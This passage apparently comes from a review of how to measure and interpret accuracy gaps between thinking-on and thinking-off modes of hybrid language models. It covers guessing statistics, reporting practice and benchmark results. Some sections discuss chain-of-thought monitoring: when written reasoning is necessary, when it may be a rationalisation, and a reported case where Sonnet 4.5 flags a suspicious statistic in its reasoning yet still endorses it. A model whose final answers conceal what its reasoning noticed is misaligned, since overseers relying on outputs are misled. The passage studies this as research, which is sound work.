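The same assumption can explain all ten losses. Suppose the model knows 67 answers in both modes, another 80 only with thinking on, and 53 in neither. On those 53, it will guess right with thinking off and wrong with thinking on about 53 × ¼ × ¾ ≈ 10 times. This example also reproduces the other three cells of the table, so the results are consistent with thinking never having harmed the model.

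Real models don't always guess this way. A model may rule out two options and choose between the rest, or favour a particular letter. If a question still makes sense without its options, removing them avoids the problem. Park and colleagues did this for their main tests. With reasoning off, GPT-5.1 scored below 10% on the open questions and about 20%, the guessing rate, when they restored the five options.

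The size of a gap also depends on how hard the questions are. A model that scores 95% with thinking off can gain at most 5 points. A small gap then shows that the model can answer most of those questions without thinking, but not how it would do on harder ones. A model that fails nearly every question in both modes will also have a small gap, but that isn't evidence that it doesn't need thinking.

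Gaps from different benchmarks are therefore hard to compare. Park and colleagues report that with reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Flash gained 4.1 points from a starting score of 75.3% on MathVista, a set of mathematics problems with images, and 75.6 points from a starting score of 11.1% on their exam questions. The model had less room to improve on MathVista, but that explains only part of the difference, since it gained about a sixth of the available points there and 85% of them on the exam.

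A floor can also mislead within a single benchmark. With reasoning off, most models in the study scored in single digits, so their gains mainly reflected how many questions they could solve with reasoning on, and they could solve more of the easy ones. In 14 of 22 model families, the gain was smaller on hard questions than on easy ones, but this doesn't mean that hard questions need less reasoning.

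### Whether a particular question needs thinking

The 70 questions that the model solved only with thinking on may include some that it can solve without thinking. If the model solves a question 30% of the time with thinking off, it will fail a single run 70% of the time. Ten failures in a row are better evidence that a question needs thinking, but the model will still fail ten times in a row about 3% of the time on a question with a 30% success rate.

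If the success rate is p, the chance of m failures in a row is (1 − p)^m. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the highest success rate consistent with the failures at 95% confidence.

| Failures in a row | Highest success rate not ruled out |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

It takes about 300 failures in a row on a question to put the model's success rate with thinking off below 1%. Testing all 70 questions this way takes about 21,000 runs. The model must also solve each question fairly reliably with thinking on, because a question it fails in both modes can't be used to measure what thinking adds.

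Multiple-choice questions with few options are a poor fit for this test because random guessing among four options succeeds 25% of the time. Partly for this reason, *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) used classification tasks with 10, 14 and 48 possible answers.

Sampling settings can also cause failures that don't reflect the model's ability. Pradhan and Goley ran Qwen3-32B without thinking at a top-p of 0.80, which limits each choice to the smallest set of most likely tokens whose combined probability reaches 80%. Under that setting, if a model gives a wrong answer 85% probability and the right one 10%, it will never output the right one. It would fail all 300 attempts, even though it could readily produce the right answer without the cutoff.

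### Reading the answer's probability

When answers are short, a single pass per question can replace hundreds of sampled runs. The researcher forces a direct answer with a prefix and reads the probability that the model gives to each possible next token. If the correct letter has a probability of 0.4%, the model would choose it about once in 250 direct answers. Bürger and colleagues read this probability after the words "The final answer is:" and, to study monitoring, treat the chain of thought as necessary when it is below 1%. Averaging the probability of the correct answer over all the questions gives the direct-answer accuracy without sampling noise.

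The method works best when the answer is one token long. For a longer answer, the researcher has to multiply the probabilities of successive tokens, then add the totals for different ways of writing the same answer, such as 1/2 and 0.5. This is impractical for a sentence, a program or a proof. The method also requires access to the model's output probabilities. If the researcher compares only the listed options, the result can hide that the model was more likely to begin an explanation.

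Accuracy with thinking on still has to come from sampling, because the answer depends on which chain of thought the model writes. Bürger and colleagues sampled 1,000 chains of thought for each version of a question. They then used a second batch of 1,000, because choosing cases and measuring them on the same samples biases the result. Similarly, some questions will seem to need thinking only because of an unlucky first run, so the researcher should measure them again on fresh runs.

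### What to report

Two accuracies are not enough for a reader to check or interpret a gap. *The Uncontrolled Variable* (2026) prints both counts of disagreements, b and c, beside each result so that readers can repeat the significance test themselves. With several runs per question, the equivalent is to publish the scores for every question. A report of a gap should state:

- the exact model version, and whether both conditions used the same weights
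- how the researcher turned thinking off, with the prompts and any answer prefix
- the temperature and other sampling settings in each mode
- the token limit, and the share of runs in each mode that reached it or gave no readable answer
- the average length of the replies with thinking off
- the number of questions, how many are related, and the number of runs per question
- both accuracies, the gap and its interval, with the guessing rate if the questions have options
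- the number of questions right in both modes, only with thinking on, only with thinking off, and in neither

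## Tasks on which thinking makes a large difference

Written reasoning raises accuracy most in mathematics, programming and logic puzzles. Researchers saw this before hybrid models existed, when they compared asking a model to reason step by step with asking it to answer immediately. Most published results are consistent with the idea that thinking helps on serial and symbolic tasks, but many of them could also reflect what developers trained their models to do.

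### The pattern before hybrid models

Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or Not to CoT?*, went through 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences and found 110 that compared a chain of thought (CoT) with direct answers. Across the 1,218 comparisons in those papers, asking for a CoT raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks (such as sorting words or following a coin through a series of flips), 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, the average score was 56.8 with a CoT and 56.1 without.

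Sprague and colleagues don't count those 0.7 points as a success for CoT. Writing out steps uses more computation than answering directly, and a fair comparison would give direct answering the same amount, for example by combining the answers to several prompts.

A problem counts as symbolic here if it translates naturally into a widely accepted formal system. For example, 12 × 4 is symbolic, but a question about where on a river someone could hold a cup upright to catch water on a sunny day is not. Some tasks fall in between, and several of the largest gains from thinking outside mathematics and logic were on tasks with a hidden calculation. One task in BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning problems, depends on counting steps, though it looks like a test of spatial sense. Another, from the MMLU exam, puts two unrelated moral questions in one, so the model has to combine two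 answers. A few gains have no such explanation, including one on a task where models have to say how confident they are.

The team also tested 14 models on 20 datasets. For the direct prompts, they instructed the model to answer immediately and checked that the answer came early in the output, so their results approximate the direct-answer gap. The largest gains were 66.9 points on GSM8K (school mathematics) and 41.6 points on MATH (competition problems). There was little or no gain on questions about common sense, language understanding and reading comprehension.

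On MMLU, which covers many subjects, the team found that as much as 95% of the overall gain from thinking came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or in the model's output. An equals sign is a good indication that calculation was involved, but it is less useful for predicting which questions will benefit, because it may appear only once the model has started to calculate.

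### Planning and execution

Sprague and colleagues divide solving a mathematical or logical problem into planning, which turns the question into a formal expression, and execution, which works out the expression. Suppose a shop receives 14 crates of 12 bottles, 9 bottles break, and 3 customers split the rest equally. The plan is (14 × 12 − 9) / 3, and execution produces 168, then 159, then 53.

Chain of thought mainly helped models carry out formal plans, which they did better than when they answered directly. They did better still when they wrote the plan and passed it to a symbolic solver, which is ordinary software for evaluating formal expressions.

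The serial-depth argument explains why execution would gain most. Each part of the plan for the bottles corresponds to a phrase in the question, so a model can work out the parts in parallel. But the subtraction needs the result 168, and the division needs the result 159. Written steps let the model start each calculation from a finished result. The finding may not carry over to competition problems, though. Planning is easy in school word problems, but it can be the harder part of a competition problem, where a solver may try several approaches before one works.

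A later experiment with Qwen3 isolates something close to planning. *Do LLMs Really Struggle at NL-FOL Translation?* (2025) asked models to translate sentences into first-order logic, a formal language for statements such as "every student passed". Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B had the same average accuracy with thinking on and off. The task is symbolic, but there is nothing to calculate once the formula is written, and the formula is several tokens long, so the model could build it piece by piece in either mode. On the study's ranking tasks, thinking raised the 30B model's score by up to 6 points.

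### Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen3 in both modes

When Anthropic announced Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it said that extended thinking gives a notable boost in mathematics and science. Comparing the model's best-known scores with a single thinking-off answer would not isolate that boost, because those scores also include the benefit of choosing among many attempts. According to Anthropic's *Claude's extended thinking* (2025), the model reached 84.8% on the science questions of GPQA with the equivalent of 256 samples per question and a second model to choose among them. *Budget for Reasoning to the Token* reports that the model's 80.0% on AIME 2024 also came from thinking in parallel.

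The Claude scores in the table come from *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), an outside evaluation that tested the model with and without thinking, and the Qwen3-32B scores come from the *Qwen3 Technical Report*. Scores are percentages, and gaps are in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Claude off | Claude on | Claude gap | Qwen3 off | Qwen3 on | Qwen3 gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
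| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 30.0 | 60.0 | 30.0 | 31.0 | 81.4 | 50.4 |
| MATH-500 (mostly easier competition problems) | 79.8 | 86.0 | 6.2 | 88.6 | 97.2 | 8.6 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | – | – | – | 29.2 | 88.8 | 59.6 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning) | 77.6 | 89.2 | 11.6 | – | – | – |
| LiveCodeBench (programming contests) | 63.2 | 87.1 | 23.9 | 31.3 | 65.7 | 34.4 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 93.9 | 97.6 | 3.7 | – | – | – |
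| GPQA-Diamond (graduate science) | 67.7 | 75.8 | 8.1 | 54.6 | 68.4 | 13.8 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 80.7 | 82.3 | 1.6 | – | – | – |
| MMLU-Redux (mostly knowledge) | – | – | – | 85.7 | 90.9 | 5.2 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 87.2 | 92.2 | 5.0 | 83.2 | 85.0 | 1.8 |

On AIME 2024, both models solved about 30% of the problems with thinking off. Thinking doubled Claude's score and added 50 points to Qwen3's. The test has only 30 problems, so Claude's scores correspond to 9 and 18 correct answers, whereas Alibaba averaged Qwen3's results over 64 attempts at each problem. Vals AI's *Claude Sonnet 4 (Thinking) evaluated on all benchmarks!* (2025) reported a similar difference for a newer Claude model, which scored 76.3% on AIME with thinking and 38.5% without. The gaps on MATH-500 are much smaller, but Qwen3 already solved nearly 90% of those problems with thinking off.

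ZebraLogic has the largest gap in the table. In its puzzles, the solver works out a whole arrangement from a set of clues, such as who lives next to whom. On AutoLogi, another set of logic puzzles in the Qwen3 report, thinking raised the same model's score only from 78.5% to 87.3%, so knowing that a benchmark tests logic is evidently not enough to predict the size of the gap. BIG-Bench Hard mixes many kinds of problem, and Claude's average gain of 11.6 points there could include equally large differences between them.

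The programming gaps need two cautions. On LiveCodeBench, Alibaba told the model to return only the program when thinking was off, but left out that restriction when thinking was on. Qwen3 therefore had little opportunity to work through a problem in its reply with thinking off, so its 34.4-point gap is closer to the difference between reasoning first and answering directly. The two models also seem to have faced different selections of problems, because the outside evaluation gave Qwen3-32B 90.8% on LiveCodeBench with thinking, far above the 65.7% Alibaba reported. HumanEval tests short functions, and Claude could write nearly all of them without a thinking block.

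GPQA questions need both scientific knowledge and reasoning, and their gaps of 8.1 and 13.8 points are smaller than those on competition mathematics but larger than those on knowledge tests. Thinking helps less on other science questions. On the benchmark *SciHorizon* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 69.9 with thinking and 66.7 without.

The gaps on knowledge tests are small, as one would expect if a model either has a fact stored or doesn't. MMLU-Redux also includes mathematical subjects, so some of Qwen3's 5.2 points may come from calculation, which would fit the equals-sign result. IFEval checks whether a reply follows instructions about things like length and format. A model can plan for these in its thinking block, but both models usually complied without one. The IFEval gap was only 0.2 points for Qwen3-235B-A22B, the largest model in the family.

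One of Alibaba's settings may have enlarged the gaps in mathematics. With thinking off, the company used a presence penalty of 1.5, which makes a model less likely to reuse tokens it has already written. With thinking on, it applied the penalty only for two creative writing tests. A worked solution repeats numbers and symbols, so the penalty could have interfered with it. However, the penalty alone is unlikely to have caused a gap of 50 points.

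The newer Qwen3.5 models provide a 2026 example with questions that involve images. In *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?*, thinking raised the accuracy of the 35B-A3B version from 52.0% to 64.4%, about the same increase as for the 27B version. Both versions scored close to chance with thinking off, because the test has two possible answers in almost equal numbers. The 9B version scored 49.0% with thinking off by giving the same answer every time. After the usual correction for guessing, the 27B version's accuracy rises from about 7% to 34%, a gap of 27 points instead of 13.6. However, the 4B version scored 4.6 points lower with thinking on.

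### Harder problems and larger gaps

AIME and MATH-500 differ in more than difficulty. Zhang and colleagues compared problems within a single benchmark, using MATH-500's five difficulty levels. They ran DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on each problem 16 times with thinking and 16 times with an empty thinking block. Accuracy was similar in both modes at levels 1 to 3, and slightly higher without thinking at level 1. Thinking gave a marked advantage only on harder problems. Across levels 1 to 4, it raised the success rate on fewer than half of the problems.

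Their results for the smaller 1.5B model show a related pattern across three benchmarks of increasing difficulty.

| Benchmark | Thinking off | Thinking on | Gap | Average tokens, off | Average tokens, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 69.8% | 79.0% | 9.2 points | 280 | 978 |
| MATH500 | 67.2% | 80.6% | 13.4 points | 658 | 4,887 |
| AIME 2024 | 14.0% | 29.4% | 15.4 points | 2,190 | 12,073 |

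With thinking off, the model still wrote 280 tokens per school mathematics problem, so the narrow gaps on easy problems mean that a short solution did almost as well as a long CoT. On hard problems, the extra length lets the model check its work and abandon an approach that fails. Anthropic found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy on mathematics rose by a similar amount each time the number of thinking tokens it could use doubled. So the gap on hard problems depends partly on how many tokens the researcher allows.

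The gap grows on harder problems partly because models get more of them wrong without thinking, which leaves more errors to correct. With thinking off, Qwen3-32B got 11.4% of MATH-500 and 69.0% of AIME 2024 wrong. Thinking removed 75% of the errors on MATH-500 and 73% on AIME, almost the same share, even though the gap was nearly six times as large on AIME. For Claude, the share rose from 31% on MATH-500 to 43% on AIME, while for the 1.5B model above it fell from 41% to 18%. A larger gap on harder problems therefore means that thinking changes the outcome on more problems, but not necessarily that it is more effective on each one.

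The gap shrinks again once problems become too hard for the model even with thinking. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* gives AIME 2024 scores for eight models trained to work with or without thinking. The smallest, with 0.6 billion parameters, scored 10.7% with thinking and 3.4% without, a gap of 7.3 points. The gap was 34.9 points for the 1.7B model and between 45 and 51 points for all the larger ones.

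### Tracking a changing state

Benchmarks such as AIME combine many skills. In *Reasoning Primitives in Hybrid and Non-Hybrid LLMs*, Rawat, Flek and colleagues (2026) built simpler tasks around two of them, which they call state-tracking and recall. State-tracking means keeping a value up to date through a series of changes, as in the box puzzle. Recall means finding the right item in the prompt. Most of the tasks require both, because the changes determine which item the model should look up.

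The researchers tested two 7-billion-parameter model families from the Olmo series. One uses an ordinary transformer, and the other combines attention with recurrent layers, which carry a running summary from one position to the next. The researchers call the second design "hybrid", referring to its architecture and not to a thinking switch. Each family has an Instruct version and a Think version with separate weights, so the difference between them is not a mode gap.

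The researchers could make each task harder by adding items to look up or changes to follow, and they generated 500 or 1,000 questions at each setting. In the table, "size 4" means 4 items and 4 changes. Where a cell gives two scores for one size, the first is the transformer's.

| Task | What the model must find | Instruct versions | Think versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo Original | A bit's value after a series of pointer swaps | 32–53% | Near 100% at size 4, close to guessing at size 64 |
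| Astro Recall | A planet's name after swaps between variables | Close to guessing | 95–97% at size 4, many unfinished runs by size 32 |
| Dyck Language | A missing closing bracket | About 33%, the guessing rate | At best 67% and 79% |
| Collisions | A final velocity after a chain of collisions | 27–40% | Near 100% on short chains, 49% and 94% at size 32 |
| DAG Arithmetic | A variable's value after layers of arithmetic | Above guessing at size 2, about 25% at size 32 | 100% up to size 8, 56% and 30% at size 32 |

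Rawat and colleagues conclude that training for written reasoning made far more difference than architecture. The Think versions were much more accurate than the Instruct versions on problems of modest size, as one would expect if the text serves as a record of the current state. On long problems, the Think versions often ran out of tokens before answering, usually because they had begun to repeat themselves. Their advantage therefore narrowed on the largest problems, as the AIME gap does for the smallest Qwen3 model.

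The Think model with recurrent layers did much better than the transformer on long chains of collisions, where each result depends on the one before, but worse on the arithmetic task, which requires looking up many separate values. The Instruct model with recurrent layers still did poorly on the collisions, so the layers' built-in way of carrying information forward did not replace the written steps.

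These tasks closely match the kind described in the serial-depth argument, but the results on small problems don't fit a hard limit on depth. On Astro Recall, the Instruct models scored close to chance even with four swaps, a chain that should be short enough for a 7-billion-parameter network to follow in one pass. It is more likely that they had never learned to do this without writing out the steps. The required reply, a single letter in a fixed format, also gave them little room to work the problem out in writing.

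### How far "serial and symbolic" explains the gaps

"Serial" fits the evidence better than "symbolic". Translation into first-order logic is a symbolic task, but thinking made no difference to it on average. In the *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card*, Anthropic reports giving the model different amounts of thinking on four biology tasks. Longer thinking helped only with finding errors in laboratory protocols. It did not help with manipulating DNA and protein sequences, which is at least as symbolic as reading a protocol.

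A serial task may also be too short to need written steps. Sprague and colleagues found no overall gain from a CoT on MuSiQue, whose questions require a few linked lookups, such as finding a film's director and then the director's birthplace. A network with dozens of layers may be able to complete two or three lookups in a single pass. School mathematics problems also have few steps, but their CoT gains were among the largest in the study. The benefit of a CoT must therefore depend on how well the model can perform each step without writing it out, as well as on the number of steps.

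The serial-depth argument applies most directly to the results of Sprague and colleagues, whose prompts required immediate answers. It applies less well to the AIME scores of Claude and Qwen3, because both models could still write steps in their replies with thinking off. Their gaps mostly reflect the difference between a long CoT and a shorter one. A problem may well need more steps than fit in an ordinary solution, especially if the solver has to try several approaches, but a model's tendency to stop early would produce the same gap.

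Training may explain that habit. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report*, Alibaba first taught its flagship models to think on mathematics, programming, logic and science problems whose answers it could check, leaving out questions that an older model could answer without a CoT. It then used reinforcement learning on another 3,995 problems. The models learned the thinking-off mode only after that, by imitating examples that also covered translation, creative writing and role-play. The largest gaps appear in the same areas Alibaba chose for training the thinking mode.

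Training records show that Qwen3-235B-A22B's AIME 2024 score rose from 70.1% to 85.1% during reinforcement learning. The number of layers stayed the same, so those 15 points came from better use of the written steps. In the last stage of Qwen3-32B's training, the gap between its GPQA scores with thinking on and off fell from 18.6 to 13.8 points, mainly because the score with thinking off improved.

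Results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet suggest the same thing. Anthropic said it had optimised the model somewhat less for competition problems in mathematics and computer science. On AIME 2024, Claude scored almost the same as Qwen3-32B with thinking off but gained 20 points less from thinking. This comparison is rough because the scores come from different evaluators, but when *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* tested both models with thinking, Qwen3-32B still led by 76.7% to 60.0%. In the same evaluation, the next model, Claude Sonnet 4, scored 91.8% on BIG-Bench Hard with thinking off, slightly more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored with thinking on, so a task that seems to need a thinking block in one model may not need one in its successor.

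Training may explain the results of Sprague and colleagues, even though they tested models from before hybrid reasoning models became widespread. They point out that developers were already training models such as Llama 3.1 to write steps when given a reasoning problem. An instruction to answer immediately may have made those models respond differently from how they were trained to.

Serial depth and training probably both contribute, and they are hard to separate because developers have reason to train thinking on tasks where written steps help. Varying the length of one task would give better evidence than comparing benchmarks. If depth is the limit, direct answers should be accurate on short chains and fail beyond some length, and practice at answering directly should increase that length only by a limited amount. If the model only lacks practice, it should fail even on short chains, as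 the Olmo Instruct models did with four swaps, and training it to answer directly should close much of the gap.

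## Tasks on which thinking makes no difference or does harm

A mode gap of zero can mean that the model answers correctly in both modes, fails in both, or gets different questions right in each. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee and colleagues (2025) reported a similar pattern on puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, whose difficulty they could raise step by step. Models without thinking did as well or better on easy puzzles, models with thinking did better on moderately hard ones, and both failed on the hardest.

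### Tasks that are too easy or too hard

The tasks in *SyntaxBench* are small operations on strings of characters. They are easy for a simple program but awkward for a language model, which reads text in tokens of several letters instead of separate letters. *SyntaxBench* tests Qwen3.6-27B with thinking on and off, on English text and on random letters. The results below come from prompts with four solved examples.

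| Task | Accuracy, thinking off | Accuracy, thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| Count the characters in a string | 98.0% | 100.0% |
| Say whether a string contains a given letter | 98.1% | 99.0% |
| Pick the longest of several strings | 97.5% | 96.5% |
| Say whether a string is a palindrome | 95.2% | 88.6% |
| Find the edit distance between two strings | 32.8% | 29.8% |
| Copy out the text between two character positions | 0.0% | 0.0% |

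The model had to reply with a single field containing the answer, so with thinking off it had little room to write out any reasoning. The difference in accuracy between thinking on and off is therefore close to the difference between thinking and answering directly. Qwen3.6 could count characters, find letters and compare lengths almost perfectly without writing anything first, so thinking could barely improve its accuracy.

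Gemma4-31B's results may not show whether thinking helps. At four examples, it scored the same in both modes to the first decimal place on those three tasks, with both English and random strings. The researchers conclude that its reasoning added nothing relevant to the decision, but their own figures show that it averaged zero thinking tokens on every task with thinking on. If those figures are right, the switch had no effect and they compared the same mode with itself. The zeros may instead be a logging error, since the researchers also report zero tokens on several tasks for GPT-OSS-20B, which they could run only with thinking.

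Copying out text by position gives a zero gap because Qwen3.6 fails with thinking on or off. The model receives a document of 200 to 500 words and two numbers, and has to return exactly the characters between those positions. It failed on all 400 documents, although counting to a distant position is a serial task and written steps should help. The best model in the study, GPT-OSS-20B with thinking, scored only 6.75%. The limit of 8,192 tokens may have contributed, because numbering characters one by one takes several tokens for each, and the English documents average 2,128 characters and the random ones 3,593.

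Neither explanation fits the results on edit distance, the smallest number of single-character changes that turns one string into another. Qwen3.6 got about a third of these problems right both with and without thinking, so it had plenty of room to improve. GPT-OSS-20B reached 89.0% with thinking, so a model can evidently solve most of these problems using written reasoning, but Qwen3.6 gained nothing from its own. A zero gap in one model therefore doesn't show that written steps can't help with the task.

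### Answers that depend on missing information

More reasoning steps cannot give a model a fact it doesn't have. Medical coding is a good example because much of it consists of conventions. A model might reason from a description of a tumour to the right organ, but nothing in the description implies that a cancer in the upper lobe of the lung has the code C34.1.

*Instruction-Tuning Large Language Models with Medical Classification Data Improves ICD Coding* (2025) tests Qwen3 models on assigning codes to German tumour diagnoses. Turning thinking on did not raise accuracy and often lowered it. Partial accuracy, which gives credit for a partly correct code, improved slightly, perhaps because thinking helped the models find the right region of the coding system but not the exact entry. Training on coding examples did improve the models.

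Missing knowledge is probably only part of the explanation. On codes from ICD-O, a separate classification for tumours, Qwen3-32B gave malformed answers 22% of the time without thinking and 18% of the time with it. Training cut the rate to 0.42%, so it taught the model the format as well as the codes. The researchers ran the thinking mode on only 10% of the test data because it was more than 100 times slower. The trained models no longer used thinking even when it was switched on, so comparing the modes after training would not have shown whether thinking helps.

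Missing information can also be about a particular person. For each of 500 people, Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, gave three open models some of the person's answers from a large German household survey and asked them to predict the person's answers to 183 other questions. Predictions on a numerical scale earned partial credit, so predicting 6 on a seven-point scale when the person had answered 5 scored 83%.

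Thinking changed each model's average accuracy by less than 2 points. Giving the models more of a person's earlier answers raised accuracy by 5.2 points on average, which suggests that accuracy was limited more by missing information than by a lack of thinking. Even with no information about the person, Qwen 3 scored about 65%, mostly by giving typical answers.

Of the three comparisons, only the one for Gemma 4 used the same weights with thinking on and off. Kinzinger and Hartmann presented the earlier answers either as a written summary or as a series of questions and answers. Thinking lowered Gemma's accuracy by an average of 1.6 points with the summary but raised it by 1.2 points with the questions and answers. Averaged over both formats, thinking lowered accuracy by 0.2 points, though the effect in single settings ranged from −3.4 to +2.6 points.

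Thinking also changed Gemma's predictions in a way that the accuracy measure didn't capture. The researchers used a correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, to measure how well the predictions separated people who gave high answers from people who gave low ones. Thinking raised the correlation by 0.036 for Gemma and by 0.073 for Qwen 3, whose thinking and non-thinking modes were separate models. A model can score well on accuracy by predicting the average answer for everyone, even though this doesn't distinguish between people. Thinking that makes no difference to accuracy may therefore still make a real difference on another measure.

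### Gains and losses that cancel out

*BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) tested models on 100 short questions that people find easy but that have a tempting wrong answer. One asks whether someone whose internet connection is down should google the troubleshooting steps or call the provider. The questions fall into 20 categories, each built around a different trap.

Claude Opus 4.6 answered 77.3% of the questions correctly with thinking off and 80.3% with thinking on. This small overall gain was the net of larger gains and losses.

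| Category | Change with thinking on, in points |
|---|---|
| Hints, requests and sarcasm that the model may take literally | +33.3 |
| Answers already stated in the question | +20.0 |
| Stereotyped default assumptions | +20.0 |
| Using a broken device to fix itself | +20.0 |
| Observing something from the wrong place | +6.7 |
| An object that has to be present, such as a car at a car wash | −6.7 |
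| Tools that require the thing they are meant to provide | −6.7 |
| Keeping track of what state something is in | −6.7 |
| Words whose scope matters, such as "exactly" and "at least" | −20.0 |

These percentages are based on very few answers. The paper describes ten runs per question, but its totals are out of 300, which means three runs. Each category has five questions and so about 15 answers, which makes a change of 20 points equal to three answers. The whole loss on words whose scope matters could therefore come from one question that the model got wrong in all three runs. Tang attributes such losses to overthinking, in which a model initially leans toward the right answer and then reasons its way to a wrong one. That is plausible, but accuracy by category can't establish it.

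The overall result reversed on a Chinese translation of the same questions, where Opus 4.6 scored 83.3% with thinking off and 80.0% with it on. Across both languages, it gave 482 correct answers out of 600 without thinking and 481 with it. Thinking seems to have changed many of the answers, but someone who saw only those totals would conclude that it did nothing.

Even category averages can hide gains and losses on individual cases. *HOLogicBench* (2026), a test of logic that deals with properties and relations as well as objects, counts these gains and losses across 1,379 cases for each of three model pairs. Only the DeepSeek-V4-Flash pair is a simple comparison of thinking on and off. The Qwen pair consists of separately trained models, and MiniMax-M3 could decide how much to think in the thinking condition. The researchers also examined 52 pairs of answers in detail. For two of the models,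 they chose equal numbers of gains and losses, so these examples can illustrate what thinking changes but not how often it helps.

### Thinking that lowers accuracy

Qwen3.6's drop in accuracy on palindromes with thinking on is too large to be chance. The statistics in *SyntaxBench* imply that, out of 800 strings, thinking turned 55 correct answers into wrong ones and only 2 wrong answers into correct ones. Almost all the change was on true palindromes, of which the model recognised 91% with thinking off and 77% with thinking on. It made no mistakes on the other strings when thinking was on.

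The loss depended on the prompt. When the researchers gave no solved examples, thinking raised accuracy from 91.9% to 95.5%. With one example, it lowered accuracy from 89.9% to 81.9%. They suggest that written reasoning makes the format of the answer vary, but every answer was readable, and a formatting problem would be unlikely to affect palindromes alone. Another possibility, which the study doesn't test, is that the examples lead the model to shorten its reasoning because they give the answer immediately. Spelling a string backwards hastily could cause more errors than not spelling it out at all.

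Thinking can also replace one kind of error with another. *IndustryCode* (2026) compares the mistakes that Doubao-1.6, a ByteDance model, makes on industrial programming tasks with thinking on and off. Thinking cut reasoning failures from 11.8% to 0.8%. But context confusion, in which the model loses track of the constraints in the prompt, rose from 1.9% to 29.2%, and misunderstandings of the problem rose from 15.0% to 30.4%. Thinking may well have improved the model's logic while making its programs less useful. On a task with few constraints, thinking might clearly help the same model.

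Another frequently cited case of harm is harder to interpret. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues, 2026) compared four thinking models with four non-thinking models, mostly instruct models, on LogiQA2, a test of logical reasoning about short texts. The thinking group scored 54.1% and the non-thinking group scored 58.4%.

Nyandwi and colleagues argue that LogiQA2 rewards quickly recognising the form of an argument. They had GPT-4o label the reasoning in each response. By its labels, instruct models skipped necessary steps in 34.2% of cases, compared with 20.3% for thinking models. When a response contained a detected error, instruct models still reached the right answer 24.5% of the time and thinking models 11.1%. On the mathematics problems in MATH-500, thinking models more often reached the right answer despite a detected error, at 40.8% compared with 17.8%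 for instruct models. But GPT-4o had the correct answer while labelling, which may have made it more likely to mark faults in responses that ended in a wrong one.

The two groups were also separately trained models. For instance, Qwen3 was compared with Qwen2.5 instruct models as its non-thinking counterparts. The instruct models could also write out their reasoning, and the researchers used prompts that ask for a CoT wherever the benchmark offered them. The 4.3-point difference is therefore between two styles of written reasoning, not between thinking on and off in one model.

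### A check the model can make but doesn't

In one case, thinking did not lead models to use the knowledge and ability they already had. Pradhan and Goley gave models a workplace conversation in which four sources disagree about a number, such as the share of customers a company keeps, and asked each model for its own estimate. In some versions, one source supported its figure with impossible statistics, such as a 95% confidence interval of 74.97% to 75.03% from 2,400 accounts. The true interval would be dozens of times wider.

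When the researchers showed the models only that claim and asked for a statistical review, Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 identified the impossible interval every time, and Qwen3-32B did so 95% of the time. But in the full conversation, impossible statistics moved the models' estimates towards the source about as much as valid ones did.

Pradhan and Goley then compared thinking on and off in these four models, with about 1,900 trials per condition. They measured influence on a scale where 0 means the estimate follows the other sources and 1 means it follows the source in question. In all four models, with thinking on or off, the influence of impossible statistics was within 0.03 of the influence of valid ones. In another of their experiments, the difference for Sonnet was larger, at 0.08, but still small compared with the influence of the source itself.

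This gap is in susceptibility, not accuracy, since the conversations have no correct answer to score. In Qwen3-32B, a plausible description of the source's method raised the source's influence by 0.24 with thinking and by 0.11 without, compared with a bare claim. Thinking made the model respond more to how rigorous a source sounded, but no better at noticing that the source's numbers were impossible.

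### What a gap of zero supports

A zero gap in accuracy is most informative when the model answers nearly everything correctly in both modes, as Qwen3.6 did when counting characters. The model did not need the thinking block to get those answers right, so the text in it may be a rationalisation rather than a record of how the model reached them.

The same inference fails for the other kinds of zero gap. Qwen3.6 could not produce the correct answer in either mode when it had to copy text by position. Equal totals on *BrainBench* would not mean that Opus 4.6 could answer the same questions in both modes. A researcher therefore needs high, above-chance accuracy with thinking off and few questions on which the modes differ before drawing any conclusion about rationalisation.

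A model can still write out reasoning in its reply when the thinking block is off. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) examines hybrid models trained by reinforcement learning with thinking off. Their accuracy in that mode rose, but experiments that altered the models' weights, activations and attention heads indicate that much of the increase came from behaviour previously associated with the thinking mode. This problem is less likely on the character tasks, because the required format left almost no room for steps in the reply.

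A model may also rely on written reasoning that it doesn't need, as the palindrome results suggest. Qwen3.6 classified 55 of the strings correctly with thinking off but incorrectly with thinking on. The cause could be the content of the CoT or some other difference between the modes, such as the prompt template. Tests that alter the written steps are needed to distinguish between these explanations.

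Written reasoning can be useful to an observer even when turning thinking on doesn't change accuracy. Pradhan and Goley had a language model read the CoTs from conversations with impossible statistics, where thinking did nothing to correct the blind spot. In the customer retention scenario, Sonnet 4.5 questioned the suspicious figure in 29.4% of its CoTs, but endorsed the source anyway in 48% of those. In one example, it called the interval "suspicious" and "unrealistically precise", then decided to give the source significant weight. Someone who saw only the final estimate would not know that the model had noticed a problem.

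The CoT was far from a complete record. In the marketing and public health scenarios, the three Claude models questioned the impossible statistic in only 0.8% to 6.3% of their CoTs. But when they reviewed the public health claim on its own, they identified the flaw at least 84% of the time. A doubt in the CoT can therefore be useful to an observer, but the absence of one is little evidence about whether the model can see the flaw.

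## Other causes of an accuracy gap

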